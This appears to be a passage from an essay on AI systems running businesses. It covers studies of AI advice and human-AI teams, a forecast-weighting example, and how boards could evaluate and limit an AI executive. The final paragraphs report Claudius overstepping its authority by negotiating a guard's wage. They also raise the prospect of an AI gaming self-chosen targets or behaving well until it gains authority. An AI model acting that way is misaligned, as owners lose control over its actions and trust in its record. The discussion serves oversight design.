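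Steve also isn't fully an AI executive, because a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. A set of rules determines whether Steve may carry out an action freely, carry it out and notify the owner, ask first, or not do it. An owner could, for example, let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 without asking.

Companies that have given an AI the title of chief executive provide even weaker evidence. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon put an AI program called Tang Yu at the head of a subsidiary, and the drinks company Dictador appointed a humanoid robot called Mika. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* notes that both only supported decisions, and that human executives still made the important ones. A rise in either company's profits therefore couldn't be credited to the AI.

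### Advice to business owners

Sceptics think the decisive comparison is between an all-AI company and one led by a human chief executive with AI advisers, as in Barak and Edelman's example of two firms. Researchers have tested AI advice in real businesses, but they have not yet compared it with AI running a business alone.

The best-known trial is already old by AI standards. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave half of a group of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor on WhatsApp, which ran on GPT-4, and the other half a standard business guide. Over five months, the mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profit on average. But businesses that had been doing well gained about 15%, and those that had been doing badly lost about 8%.

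Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which suggestions they followed. The weaker owners tended to take generic advice, such as cutting prices and advertising more. An AI adviser that offers ten ideas leaves the hardest part, choosing one, to the human. This supports Barak and Edelman insofar as good human judgement made the advice more useful. It also suggests that the weaker owners would have gained the most from a system that could choose well by itself, which GPT-4 couldn't.

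AI advice can also mislead professionals. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group do business tasks with or without GPT-4. The AI greatly improved their product development work. Another task asked them to use sales figures and interviews to advise a chief executive on which brand to invest in. About 84% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60 to 70% of those with it, because many AI users accepted its plausible but wrong analysis. A later trial at Procter & Gamble, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), found that one person with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two people without it. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it couldn't measure what the person added.

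### When two heads are worse than one

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pools 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. People with AI did clearly better than people without it, but they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations on average. If results follow a bell curve, a random combined result would beat a random result from the better one alone about 44% of the time.

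Adding AI improved results where people alone outperformed AI, but adding people made results worse where AI alone outperformed people. Losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed signs of a gain. The experiments date from before mid-2023, and most of the AI systems in them were far simpler than today's.

Newer results mostly fit the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. But the researchers wrote careful instructions for the model and didn't train the doctors to use it. In the Kickstarter tournament, the best model also did worse when combined with the best investor.

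Simple arithmetic explains why a weaker partner can do harm. Suppose an AI system and an executive both forecast demand for batteries. Neither errs systematically in one direction, and the typical size of their errors is a for the AI and h for the executive. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of the combined forecast that should come from the executive is

w = (a² − ρah) / (a² + h² − 2ρah).

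This falls to zero once ρ reaches a/h. The table assumes that the AI is typically off by 10% and the executive by 20%.

| Correlation of errors | Plain average is off by | Best combination is off by | Executive's share in the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2% | 8.9% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 12.2% | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 10% | None |

In all three cases, a simple average of the two forecasts is worse than the AI forecast alone. An executive whose errors are twice as large as the AI's can still improve the forecast, but only if she makes different mistakes and her forecast is given little weight. Her forecast adds nothing if she reads the same reports as the AI and draws similar conclusions.

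### Which changes help

People and AI systems make different mistakes when the people know something the AI system doesn't. Luna monitors the shop through photographs, and keeps asking an assistant to pick up an electrical cover in the floor that it has mistaken for a coaster. The assistant can see what it is and leaves it alone. An executive may also know things an AI system doesn't, such as that the head of sales is about to leave.

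An executive has to be selective about overruling an AI adviser. Suppose the AI picks the better of two options 80% of the time and she does so 60% of the time, independently of each other. When they disagree, the AI is right in about 73% of cases. If she knows a decisive fact in five of 100 decisions, she might get all five right where the AI would have got two, a gain of three. But if she also overrules the AI on a hunch in ten other cases, she gets about three right where the AI would have got seven. The company then ends up with one fewer good decision than if she had always followed the AI.

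Companies had this problem with much simpler programs. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), by Robert Fildes and colleagues, examined more than 60,000 computer-generated sales forecasts that staff at four companies could adjust. Large adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, probably because people made them when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion. Small ones often made the forecasts worse, and people adjusted upwards too often. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, found much the same for hiring at 15 companies that screened applicants with a test. Workers left sooner when they were hired by managers who overruled the test more often. Those were low-paid service jobs, and a board choosing a head of division may have more private information.

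A human can also add value by checking the AI's work. The employee who stopped Claudius from making an illegal onion futures contract wasn't a better shopkeeper, but knew the relevant law. Checking helps only when people can spot the AI's mistakes, and someone who didn't know that law would have missed this one. As systems improve, the remaining mistakes will presumably be harder to spot, and more of people's objections will be wrong.

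A company may need a human's authority even if her judgement adds nothing. Someone has to sign contracts and answer for harm. An economist in Stockholm raised the example of a customer getting food poisoning at Mona's café. A human chief executive who mainly signs documents could leave nearly every decision to the AI. The all-AI firm would then have little advantage over hers, but only because she did almost none of an executive's work.

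### How a board could judge an AI executive

Any owner who delegates this much has to find out whether the system can be trusted with it, much like Cotra's eight-year-old. If the strategy is to build a battery factory, the owner won't be able to tell from the accounts for years. A board could instead ask for forecasts of what should happen along the way, such as when the permits will arrive, what a cell will cost next spring and how many carmakers will have signed contracts. Steve already does something like this, as its proposals can include a forecast, a time frame and a level of confidence, which it later compares with the result.

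With 20 forecasts a month, the board could tell an executive who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time in less than ten months, rather than the nearly forty years needed with major decisions alone. Related forecasts are not independent, so the real time would be longer. The board would also have to choose the questions, because an AI executive that set its own could pick easy ones, or hit its targets by spending too much on them.

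Forecasts about permits and prices can show whether the executive understands the project and give early warning if the plan was based on false assumptions, but even accurate ones don't prove that the factory is a good idea. To judge the choice itself, the board could ask several systems for a strategy before committing any money, and keep the rejected plans along with their forecasts. It could then see which systems forecast the market accurately, though it would never learn how the rejected plans would have turned out. The systems would need to come from different developers, so that they didn't share blind spots as Cash and Claudius did.

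Unlike a person's record, an AI executive's also goes out of date when the underlying model is replaced. Anthropic changed the model behind Claudius at least twice within a year. If a company did the same, the model that proposed the factory would have been replaced many times before the results came in. The current version might be better, but the board would have judged an earlier one. The board could test the current version on the old decisions, provided that the model had no information about how they turned out.

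Most boards would probably start with small, reversible decisions and widen the system's authority as its record grew. Skyfall's approval rules work roughly this way. A board would also need to limit total spending over a month or a year, because a thousand refunds of $30 cost as much as one refund of $30,000, and Cash's refunds tripled while its discounts fell. A good record with small sums is weak evidence about large ones, because a system with the goal of gaining authority would have good reason to behave well until it had it.

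An AI executive may also overstep its authority. In the second phase of Project Vend, after a report of shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating an hourly wage with an employee it wanted as a security guard. Anthropic notes that it had no authority to hire anyone. A board therefore needs technical limits that an AI executive can't cross or change, as well as instructions. Claudius, for example, could search for suppliers but had no way to pay them, so a person had to approve every purchase. This kind of limit protects the company's money but not its reputation or legal position, because an AI executive that can write emails can still make customers promises it has no authority to make.
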